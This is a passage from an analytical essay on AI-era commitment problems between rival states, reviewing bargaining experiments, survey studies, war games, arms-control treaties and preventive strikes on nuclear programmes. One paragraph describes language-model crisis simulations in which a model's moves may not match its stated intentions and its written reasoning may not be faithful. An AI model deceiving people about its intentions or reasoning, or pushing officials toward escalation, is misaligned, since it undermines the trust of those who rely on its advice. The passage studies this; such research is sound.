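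After each round, the computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. The chance of another round was 70% for 36 of the 72 students and 30% for the other 36. Fearon's condition for war holds only in the 70% game. There, fighting at once was worth about 2.13 points on average to the declining player. Accepting an offer was worth at most 1.56, even if the rising player gave up the first round's entire point, because the rising player could demand a large share in every later round. In the 30% game, there would probably be no later rounds, and an offer of 0.73 should have been enough to prevent a fight. The theory therefore predicts a fight every time in the 70% game and none in the 30% game.

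Each student played everyone else in the session once, then played them all again. The table gives the share of first-round offers that declining players rejected.

| First-round offers | 70% chance of another round | 30% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 43% | 24% |
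| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 61% | 35% |

Across all offers, a difference appeared only once the students had some practice. Even then it was 12 percentage points, compared with the 100 the theory predicts, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Low offers explain part of the shortfall. In the shorter game, rising players offered an average of 0.63 the second time they played, so declining players had good reason to reject many of their offers. Among offers of 0.7 or more, the gap was 26 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is the study's best evidence for the theory, although the comparison is less controlled because the students chose what to offer.

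In the longer game, declining players still accepted 39% of these generous offers, even though fighting was worth more in theory. Some may have hoped for fair treatment later. A player who received the whole first point and expected half of every later one would have done slightly better by accepting than by fighting (2.17 against 2.13). But with a first offer of 0.8, the same player would have done better to fight, so this hope cannot explain every acceptance. Others may have disliked the risk of fighting, which carried a 30% chance of losing and ending up 0.2 points down.

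People were therefore more willing to accept a risky peace than the model's perfectly rational players. Leaders may be less willing than the students were, because the students' choices moved closer to the model's predictions with practice. Tingley looked for the same effect in a game theory class, where some students played the longer game before a lecture on repeated games and others played it afterwards. Those who had heard the lecture made higher offers. They were also about 9% more likely to reject offers, but the margin of error ran from 5% less likely to 25% more likely, so the lecture may have had no effect on fighting.

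In the experiment, the prospect of dealing with each other again made fighting more common, because it gave the declining player more to lose from the other's future strength. This qualifies the usual explanation that international promises survive because states expect future dealings. An AI agreement that binds the same two powers together for decades could also make fighting more likely, if both expect one of them to pull far ahead.

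Tingley's players could not make binding promises, so his results do not measure how much such promises would help. He suggested testing whether costless talk would be enough to prevent the fights or whether players would need something costly. Based on his numbers for the longer game, the declining player should accept the whole first point plus a guaranteed 49% of every later one. The rising player would also gain from this deal, averaging about 1.2 points instead of the 0.8 it would get from a fight. Without enforcement, however, the rising player could break the promise in the second round and keep 76% of each point instead of 51%, gaining about 0.83 points on average. A deposit of 0.85 points, forfeited if it broke the promise, should therefore prevent a fight. Students would have to play the game with the deposit to show how many of the remaining fights it prevents.

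In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) designed laboratory games to separate two causes of war that Fearon had identified, private information and the inability to commit. The commitment problem sharply increased how often players ended up in conflict. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference.

The second finding fits Powell's argument that honest disclosure cannot prevent a war caused by a coming power shift. But an experiment can miss a small effect, and the players in Quek's game knew that a shift was coming. A government watching a foreign AI programme may not know whether one is coming, so inspection could still prevent the mistaken attacks that Debs and Monteiro's model predicts.

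The obvious objection to both studies is that losing a few dollars is nothing like losing a war. The usual defence is that the formal models depend only on the relative sizes of the payoffs, which an experimenter can reproduce in dollars. This is a fair reply if the aim is to test the models, but it does not establish whether people become more cautious or more desperate when their country is at risk, and either seems possible. Quek tried to address the objection by comparing his results with Japan's 1941 decision to go to war, where he found similar reasoning.

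### Do people believe an assurance?

Unlike the players in these games, real states have a past that others can judge, and a good record might make a promise easier to believe. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), using a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. They gave different versions of a story to randomly chosen groups and compared their answers.

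Respondents read that in 2025 China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader threatened "active measures" if the United States refused, and said that he otherwise looked forward to peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Respondents also read that China had agreed in 2020 to divide another group of islands with Vietnam. Some read that China had kept to this deal, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

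The researchers then asked, on five-point scales, how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces later even if the United States gave in. They also asked, on a four-point scale, how firmly the United States should resist.

| Change in the story | Belief in China's assurance | Belief in China's threat | Willingness to resist |
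|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger in the region | −0.18 | +0.40 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | +0.34 | no clear effect | −0.29 |

Greater strength made China's threats easier to believe and its assurances harder to believe, as the commitment problem would lead us to expect. A good record offset the doubts about its assurances without making its threats look weaker. Respondents who read that China had kept its deal were about 13% less willing to resist.

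Greater power made China's assurances only somewhat less credible, and respondents were on balance more willing to give in to a stronger China. Cebul and colleagues warn against generalising from this. The typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so added strength could still make the threat much more convincing. If everyone already believed a state's threats, becoming stronger would mostly make its assurances less credible. A state with a long lead in AI might well be in that position.

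Even the good record raised average confidence in the assurance only from about 1.7 to just under 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. At that level, respondents thought China was roughly as likely as not to make further demands. Survey scales don't convert neatly into probabilities, but an even chance of failure is far above the 20% risk that the rival would tolerate in the illustrative version of Patell and Guest's game.

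The story also compared a stronger China with a weaker one, whereas a deploying state's rival has to judge whether a promise made before a shift in power will be kept after it. Cebul and colleagues point out that a reputation can work in two ways. It may reveal that a state has limited aims, which reduces uncertainty but cannot prevent a war caused by a coming power shift. It may also be valuable to the state, which then has something to lose by cheating. Only the second effect could ease the commitment problem, and a decisive strategic advantage would weaken that effect.

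Members of the public are imperfect stand-ins for the officials who would assess an AI pledge. Cebul and colleagues argue that using a public sample made their test harder, because experienced officials are better at thinking several moves ahead and should therefore pay more attention to what happens after a concession. They found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers, which is some reason to trust the direction of the effects, though not their size.

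### Who punishes a broken promise of restraint?

In the story about Vietnam, a China that pressed for more both broke a deal and behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression alone. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, separated the two in a survey of 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Every respondent read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. The behaviour was the same in both versions, so any difference in responses came from the broken promise.

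When respondents knew about the earlier commitment, their belief in China's future commitments fell by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by 0.16, and the share of believers fell by five percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. Breaking a vague promise in a dispute that did not directly involve the United States was therefore enough to reduce a state's credibility, but the reduction was more than twice as large for a rival than for an ally.

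This pattern would be a problem for an American pledge about AI. If people in allied countries judge the United States as leniently as Americans judged Japan, the countries whose goodwill matters most to Washington would punish it least for breaking the pledge. Its rivals would judge it more harshly, but they probably trust it less already and have less goodwill to withdraw.

Takei also asked whether respondents supported the country's change of policy, wanted to work with its government, and trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons (four for each country) showed a significant penalty, and none showed a larger penalty for China than for Japan. Respondents no longer believed the country's promises but were still willing to cooperate with it on matters of common concern. A state that cared more about trade and joint projects than about being believed might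 therefore lose little by breaking a promise. Takei also does not show that the prospect of being penalized for breaking a promise makes observers more likely to believe it beforehand.

A government might fear its own voters more than foreign opinion. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues compared a president who threatens force and then backs down with one who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. The second case is closer to breaking a pledge of restraint. They found that Americans disapproved of a president who broke a promise to stay out, and Quek found a similar penalty in 2017 for breaking a commitment to peace.

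*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), by Takei and Paolino, reports a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. It again found that citizens punished a leader who backed down from a threat. Unlike the original, it found that they were no less supportive of a leader who entered a conflict after promising to stay out than of one who had been consistent. The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint may depend on the time and the circumstances. That makes it a poor basis for an AI agreement, which would have to hold through many changes in public mood.

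A domestic penalty can reassure a rival only if the rival knows about it. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans to judge a foreign state that had threatened their country. Respondents correctly saw that its leader would face a penalty at home for not following through, and they thought the penalty would be no smaller in a dictatorship than in a democracy. This counts against the common assumption that only democracies can bind themselves through public statements, and it suggests that Americans might not dismiss a public Chinese pledge merely because China has no competitive elections. But the study deals with threats, and the evidence that voters punish inconsistency is much stronger for threats than for promises of restraint. It is therefore uncertain whether breaking a promise of restraint would bring a domestic penalty for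 rivals to recognise.

### War games and language models

In a war game, people play governments or companies in an unfolding crisis, and referees decide what happens after each move. Survey respondents answer only once, and students in a bargaining game can only do what the rules allow, but a war game team can offer inspections, attach conditions to a pledge, or sabotage a rival while negotiating with it. War games are therefore useful for finding moves that nobody had included in a model and for showing how one team misreads another's offer.

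War games are of limited use for estimating how likely a move is. Suppose researchers run the same AI crisis 40 times and a team resorts to sabotage in 24 of the games. That is 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The margin applies only to further runs of the same game with similar players, and doesn't account for how the game was designed. The designers may have told everyone at the start that one side was a year from superintelligence, even though analysts disagree most about how likely that belief is. The referees also decided how often sabotage worked, and teams would probably have tried it less if it had failed more often.

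The players in a single game also influence one another, so 40 games with six players each provide 40 observations, not 240. Players who know the game will end that afternoon have no long-term reputation to protect, and may attack more readily than a government would. Others may behave unusually well because colleagues are watching. It is not known in general which of these errors is larger. Comparing versions of a game is more reliable than counting outcomes in one. If teams that could inspect each other's data centres resorted to sabotage half as often as teams that could not, this would be evidence about the effect of inspection, provided that the organisers had assigned the teams at random and changed nothing else.

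Researchers have also had large language models play the leaders. These simulations cost little to repeat, and they produce a record of intentions, reasoning and moves that no government would supply. The model states what it intends to do and writes out its reasoning before it chooses a move, so researchers can count how often the move matches the statement. A mismatch may reflect a change of plan after the other side moved rather than deceit, and the written reasoning may not be a faithful account of how the model chose.

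These simulations are weak evidence about human governments. A model has no country to lose and does not answer to voters. Its training data also includes a great deal of human writing about crises, including the theories under test, so a model that attacks a rising rival may only be reproducing what strategists have written. Repeated runs of one model also capture less variety than a survey of different leaders would. The results matter more directly if officials ask such models for advice in a crisis, since a model's tendency to escalate or disregard a pledge could then affect what the government does.

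| Design | Who makes the choices | What it can establish | Main weakness as evidence about AI pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory game | Students playing for small sums | Whether a change in incentives changes how often people fight | The rules fix how far power will shift, and everyone knows it |
| Survey experiment | Members of the public | Whether a particular fact makes a promise easier or harder to believe | Respondents do not bear the consequences of being wrong |
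| War game | People in the roles of governments or companies | Which moves and misunderstandings can arise | Designers and referees decide what is possible and what works |
| Language-model simulation | A language model | How a given model's stated intentions compare with its actions | A model does not share a government's fears or interests |

The laboratory games are the most informative of these about the commitment problem itself, because their players have to choose before power shifts and then bear the consequences. The surveys are more useful for learning what would make a pledge believable, and the strongest effect in them came from a record of keeping earlier promises.

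## The historical record of arms-control pledges

Governments have made promises about powerful weapons for more than a century, with far more at stake than in any experiment. They kept some limits for years with hardly any inspection, secretly broke one ban on a huge scale, and openly abandoned several other agreements.

### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but it assigns no one to check that they comply. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

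The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of the work in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign governments could not prove them wrong. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

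The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so biological weapons added little to its security, yet it violated the Biological Weapons Convention for two decades. A rival therefore cannot assume that a state will keep a pledge merely because breaking it seems to offer little. Without inspections, the Soviet Union also could not verify that the United States had kept its word. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, said he believed that the Americans were running a secret programme of their own until he toured their old sites in 1991, 22 years after the United States had ended its programme.

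### What inspectors could count

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the most intrusive checks of any arms agreement. Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them in front of international inspectors, who had verified the destruction of all 72,304 declared tonnes by July 2023. Before the pandemic, inspectors also visited about 240 commercial chemical sites a year. A member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years.

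The Chemical Weapons Convention's checks worked much better on declared weapons than on hidden ones. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later held its government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Although such an attack could terrorise a town, it could not change the balance between major powers. Those powers had found chemical weapons of limited military use, which made the weapons easier to give up.

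Nuclear weapons mattered far more to their owners. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, so inspectors checked these in person. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the host declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile at a base, and the visiting inspectors chose one missile to check.

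Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, an early American government summary. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that by 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications about their forces. Inspectors could check the warheads on at most ten missiles a year. If a tenth of all missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would expose at least one violation about 65% of the time. If only one missile in fifty did, the chance would be about 18%. The inspections were therefore likely to expose large violations but could easily miss small ones, which was acceptable because a few extra warheads would not have let either side disarm the other. A limit on AI could not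 tolerate small violations in the same way if a single forbidden training run could produce a system that gave one side a decisive advantage.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. Even without Russian data or inspections, the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia did not go far above the treaty's limits in 2024, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year.

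New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits informally for another year, and that the United States never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. The dispute that had stopped the treaty's checks was about a war in Europe and had little to do with the weapons themselves. Similarly, China suspended nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Inspectors could also lose access to AI data centres because of disputes unrelated to AI.

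### The naval treaties

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships, and Japan could keep 315,000. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller ships. Neither treaty provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes the British Admiralty's view that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but it would have given a navy little advantage.

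The main limits held for over a decade and then failed because Japanese politics changed, a type shift that inspections could not have prevented. Many Japanese officers resented Japan's lower limit. In 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had pushed the London treaty through, and in 1932 naval officers killed one of his successors. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits at the end of 1936.

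Japan's rivals had plenty of warning, because the first of its new giant battleships, the *Yamato*, did not enter service until December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice of withdrawal. The United States had begun rebuilding its own fleet long before. Two years' notice of withdrawal from an AI agreement would be much less useful if the leading state could build a decisive system within months of leaving. The *Yamato*'s builders also hid it from view, and American intelligence underestimated its guns for most of the war, which suggests that the Admiralty was too confident about what spies could see.

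Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that the uncertainty created by domestic political change, such as a change of leaders, sometimes enables rivals to agree to limit their weapons.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

The naval powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in. They argue that states often refuse because inspectors learn too much. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If they learn enough, their state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

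Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in one period, and G is how much better off the arming state is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished. S is the reward for complying, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A state that cheats loses the reward if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes obvious.

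Suppose k is 1, G is 40 and S is 10. If a secret attempt has a 20% chance of success, the watching state needs at least a 62.5% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 25%, the watching state needs about an 87% chance of detection. Now suppose any access that gives more than an 80% chance of detection would also show the watching state how to win a war. An agreement is then possible in the first case but not in the second, even though both sides would still be better off with one.

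Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible, however powerful the banned weapon, if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of cheating at once and could respond as quickly as it could without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. But in their model, power shifts only if a state builds what the agreement forbids, whereas state A in the opening example grew strong through permitted research.

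### Iraq, Britain and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three sets of negotiations: over Iraq's weapons after 1990, between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but it is unclear how much of that spending better inspection could have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases, so the failures they explain may not be typical.

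Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for both concealing weapons work and protecting his life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

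Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspection, and avoided the war, if inspection had not endangered Saddam Hussein. The evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors is strong, but the claim about the war is less certain, because Iraq intended to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended and some American officials wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons.

Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how weak they were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections to verify an arms-control pledge would therefore have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

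The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Mobile missiles were harder to see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead relied on more limited visits. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

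Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as its terms provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile after the inspections had ended. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### What inspectors would see in a data centre

Like battleships, the largest data centres are expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. But the computing inside them can switch from civilian to military use, much as an interwar aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Rival states could therefore check a limit on the number of very large data centres mostly from outside, but they would need access to the computing itself to check a limit on how a state uses its AI.

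*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points to another difficulty besides the similarity of civilian and military AI. When a technology is embedded throughout a state's armed forces and economy, inspectors will see more that the state wants to hide.

An inspector who could read every job on a company's chips might learn its training methods, its customers' secrets and its military work. The inspector might also be able to copy the model's weights, whereas a Soviet inspector could not take away an American missile. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets during challenge inspections by letting the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. In a data centre, this would hide what the inspectors had come to examine. AI would need something closer to the missile sensor, and whether engineers can build it is a technical question.

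Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safer at civilian sites that hold few other secrets. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, provided for close monitoring of civilian plants but not of certain military bases. Most leading American AI developers are private companies, so access should be easier to grant now than after they take on more secret military work. An international inspectorate could also limit its reports to whether a state was complying, but Iraq's experience explains why a state might doubt that the inspectors would keep their other findings secret.

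States could avoid inspecting the inside of data centres by limiting civilian and military computing together. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but might have harmed the civilian economy too much. A low limit on all large data centres would likewise sacrifice medical and industrial uses of AI. War on the Rocks (2026) adds that governments are reluctant to accept any limit while they remain so unsure what military advantages AI will bring.

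### Did the treaties change anything?

States choose which promises to make, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they promised what they already intended to do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in general in 1996. If 50 states sign a ban on a weapon that 45 of them never wanted, and two of the other five cheat, the overall compliance rate is 96%, but the rate among the five states that were tempted is only 60%. An AI pledge would matter most for states that are tempted to break it.

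The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more sceptical and doubts that hostile governments will ever limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. Coe and Vaynman's theory also implies that the treaties we can study come mostly from the easier cases. It predicts agreements without inspections only where outsiders can see cheating well enough or where cheating offers little. The biological weapons ban seems to fit the second condition from the American point of view. Outsiders could see almost nothing, but the United States had already given up its own germ weapons as being of little use, and it probably underestimated how much the Soviet Union wanted them.

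States tend to join treaties they would have followed anyway, but this does not explain all compliance. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, some of them half built, which they would probably not have done without an agreement. The effect of New START is harder to judge. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States and Russia both planned their new weapons on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. Each could now nearly double its deployed arsenal, starting with its bombers, which it could load within days or weeks.

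If both countries add many warheads now that the treaty has expired, it was probably restraining them. If neither does, the limits may have suited them anyway, or each may fear that the other would add warheads in response. The two countries have not begun negotiating a replacement. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised to discuss nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

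### Promises to a weaker state

Most of these agreements were between states that could each respond to a breach by building more weapons. Ukraine and Libya, like the rivals of a dominant AI power, could do little if a stronger state broke its word.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, but Moscow kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine security assurances as it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their promises, listed in the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum*, included respecting Ukraine's borders and refraining from force and economic coercion. By June 1996 Ukraine had sent all the warheads to Russia.

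Russia breached the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994) when it seized Crimea in 2014 and when it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine could detect the breach without inspectors but could not deter it, because the memorandum did not oblige Britain or the United States to fight and Russia could veto action by the Security Council. According to the text in the UN's treaty collection, Ukraine registered the memorandum there in October 2014, months after losing Crimea.

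Between its 1994 pledge to respect Ukraine's borders and its annexation of Crimea in 2014, Russia recovered from its economic collapse (a power shift) and changed presidents (a type shift). Vladimir Putin also suggested in 2014 that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state to which Russia had made no commitments. A dominant AI power could use a similar excuse for breaking an agreement if a rival's government changed.

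Russia gave Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan almost identical security assurances on the same day in 1994, but has invaded only Ukraine. Its relations with each country seem to explain its conduct better than the wording of the assurances. Ukraine might not have been safer if it had kept the Soviet warheads on its territory. It would have needed time and money to gain control of them, and Russia or the West might have acted to stop it.

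The assurances Libya received were much vaguer. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Foreign experts removed the nuclear equipment, and the two governments largely delivered the better relations and end to sanctions they had offered. They signed no treaty promising to leave him in power. When he used force against an uprising in 2011, the Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. NATO aircraft attacked his forces, and rebels killed him that October.

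Western governments could argue that they had broken no promise, because Gaddafi's treatment of his own people had created a new situation. But North Korea's foreign ministry said in March 2011 that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to prepare the country for invasion. Gaddafi had not been entirely honest either, since Libya's new government found chemical weapons that he had never declared. His nuclear programme was years from producing a bomb in 2003, so it is unclear whether keeping it would have saved him.

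Unlike Ukraine and Libya, a rival such as China could accept a pledge about American AI without giving up its nuclear arsenal, so it could still punish a breach unless AI made that arsenal useless. In other ways, the rival could be worse off. Ukraine could see Russian troops on its territory, but a government might not notice that a foreign AI system was manipulating its politics. Russia also seized part of Ukraine about 20 years after promising to respect its borders. If AI progress is very fast, a deploying state's power and intentions could change as much in a small fraction of that time.

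## The historical record of force against feared weapons programmes

Ukraine and Libya had to rely on promises from stronger states. A state that is still stronger than its rival can instead attack the programme it fears before the weapon exists. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in states without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked the heavy water plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's bomb project, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. The only unexpected raids he found were Israel's, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

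Roughly 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and attackers have hit the programmes of only four: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Iraq also fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 but missed. Other governments considered attacks but did not carry them out. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant in the 1970s, but the United States refused.

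### Which programmes attract an attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if the two had fought before, if their foreign policies conflicted, and if a highly autocratic government ran the programme. In 2020, Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for earlier violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but it cannot uncover plans that governments have kept secret.

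In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks regardless of what it thinks of its opponent's character. Real governments seem to have cared a good deal about character when deciding whether to attack. The United States never considered bombing British nuclear plants in the early 1950s, and Israel left Algeria's alone, partly because Israel and Algeria had never fought a major war. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to reassure a rival, but governments apparently judge one another by past wars and political systems, which a new pledge does little to change. The effect of autocracy on the risk of attack is also hard to separate from that of alliances, since several of the democracies that wanted the bomb were friends of the states best able to stop them.

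Fuhrmann and Kreps also concluded that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation deterred attacks, but officials have often said otherwise. According to Fuhrmann, the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean sites partly because it thought the military consequences would be too severe, and Indian officials feared that the world would condemn a raid on Kahuta. One possible explanation is that the data include attacks that governments only considered. A government that drops its plans for fear of retaliation has still considered an attack, so such data are better evidence of what leads governments to consider attacking than of what finally stops them.

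### What the strikes achieved

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme, while wartime attacks did less because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The most successful strikes came long before the target was close to having a weapon, when an attacker has the weakest legal case and can expect the most criticism.

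Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian and destroyed the centre of Iraq's known nuclear programme. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors had access to it. Saddam Hussein responded by putting more effort into enriching uranium, according to a commentary in 19FortyFive. Much of that work was secret, and in 1991 American bombers missed some Iraqi sites because planners did not know about them. The raid therefore delayed the programme but moved it to places that were harder to inspect or bomb.

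Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed at al Kibar in 2007. The strike may not be the only reason, because Syria was poor, had depended on North Korean help, and fell into civil war four years later.

### Why some governments held back

| Programme | Decision | How the target could hit back | Prospects of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The United States held back | An army able to overrun Western Europe | Few bombs and little idea where the sites were |
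| China, early 1960s | The United States held back | A huge army and possible Soviet support | Incomplete intelligence, and probably only a temporary delay |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States considered an attack, then made a deal | Artillery within range of Seoul | One main complex in a known place |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed | Very little, with its army fighting Iran | One reactor, not yet running |
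| Iraq, 2003 | The United States invaded | A weak army after a lost war and years of sanctions | Occupation would end any programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed | Missiles, but much weaker forces | One reactor, not yet running |

The United States had a nuclear monopoly until August 1949 but only about 50 bombs in 1948. The CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, so there seemed to be no hurry to attack. Washington had offered in 1946 to give up its bombs once an international agency controlled all dangerous nuclear work, but Moscow wanted the Americans to disarm first. Neither side trusted the other's promises enough to go first, and the arms race went ahead without a war.

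President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. His officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland and even using small nuclear weapons against China's nuclear plants. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify the risks of a strike. American analysts also expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but the one China tested that October used enriched uranium, so a raid on the suspected plutonium reactor would have missed the source of the bomb.

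North Korea is the most useful case for separating the two explanations. The Pentagon thought it could destroy the country's exposed main nuclear complex, yet the United States still preferred a deal. Fear of retaliation therefore seems to matter even when a strike would probably work, although the offer of a deal also made restraint easier. The states that were attacked could do much less harm in return than North Korea could. This fits the model in *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict and new nuclear programmes. In that model, war becomes more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker than its opponent, and transitions between near equals are not especially dangerous.

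Would-be attackers often wanted another power's support. The United States sounded out the Soviet Union about action against China's nuclear programme in 1963, and the Soviet Union did the same with the United States in 1969. Neither got help or went ahead. Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. He refused because he feared the diplomatic "blowback", so Israel bombed it alone. Israel's leaders then kept quiet, which allowed Syria's president to deny that anything important had happened and made it easier for him not to retaliate.

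The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was far larger than any of these raids, and the programme it was meant to stop did not exist. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, presents it as an example of Debs and Monteiro's theory that uncertainty about a hidden programme can cause a war. The political scientist David Lake objected that nearly everyone in the Bush administration was certain that Iraq had one. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but the invasion went ahead. If Lake is right, better inspection might not have helped, because officials who were already certain would have taken an empty site as proof that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons.

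### Iran and the agreement of 2015

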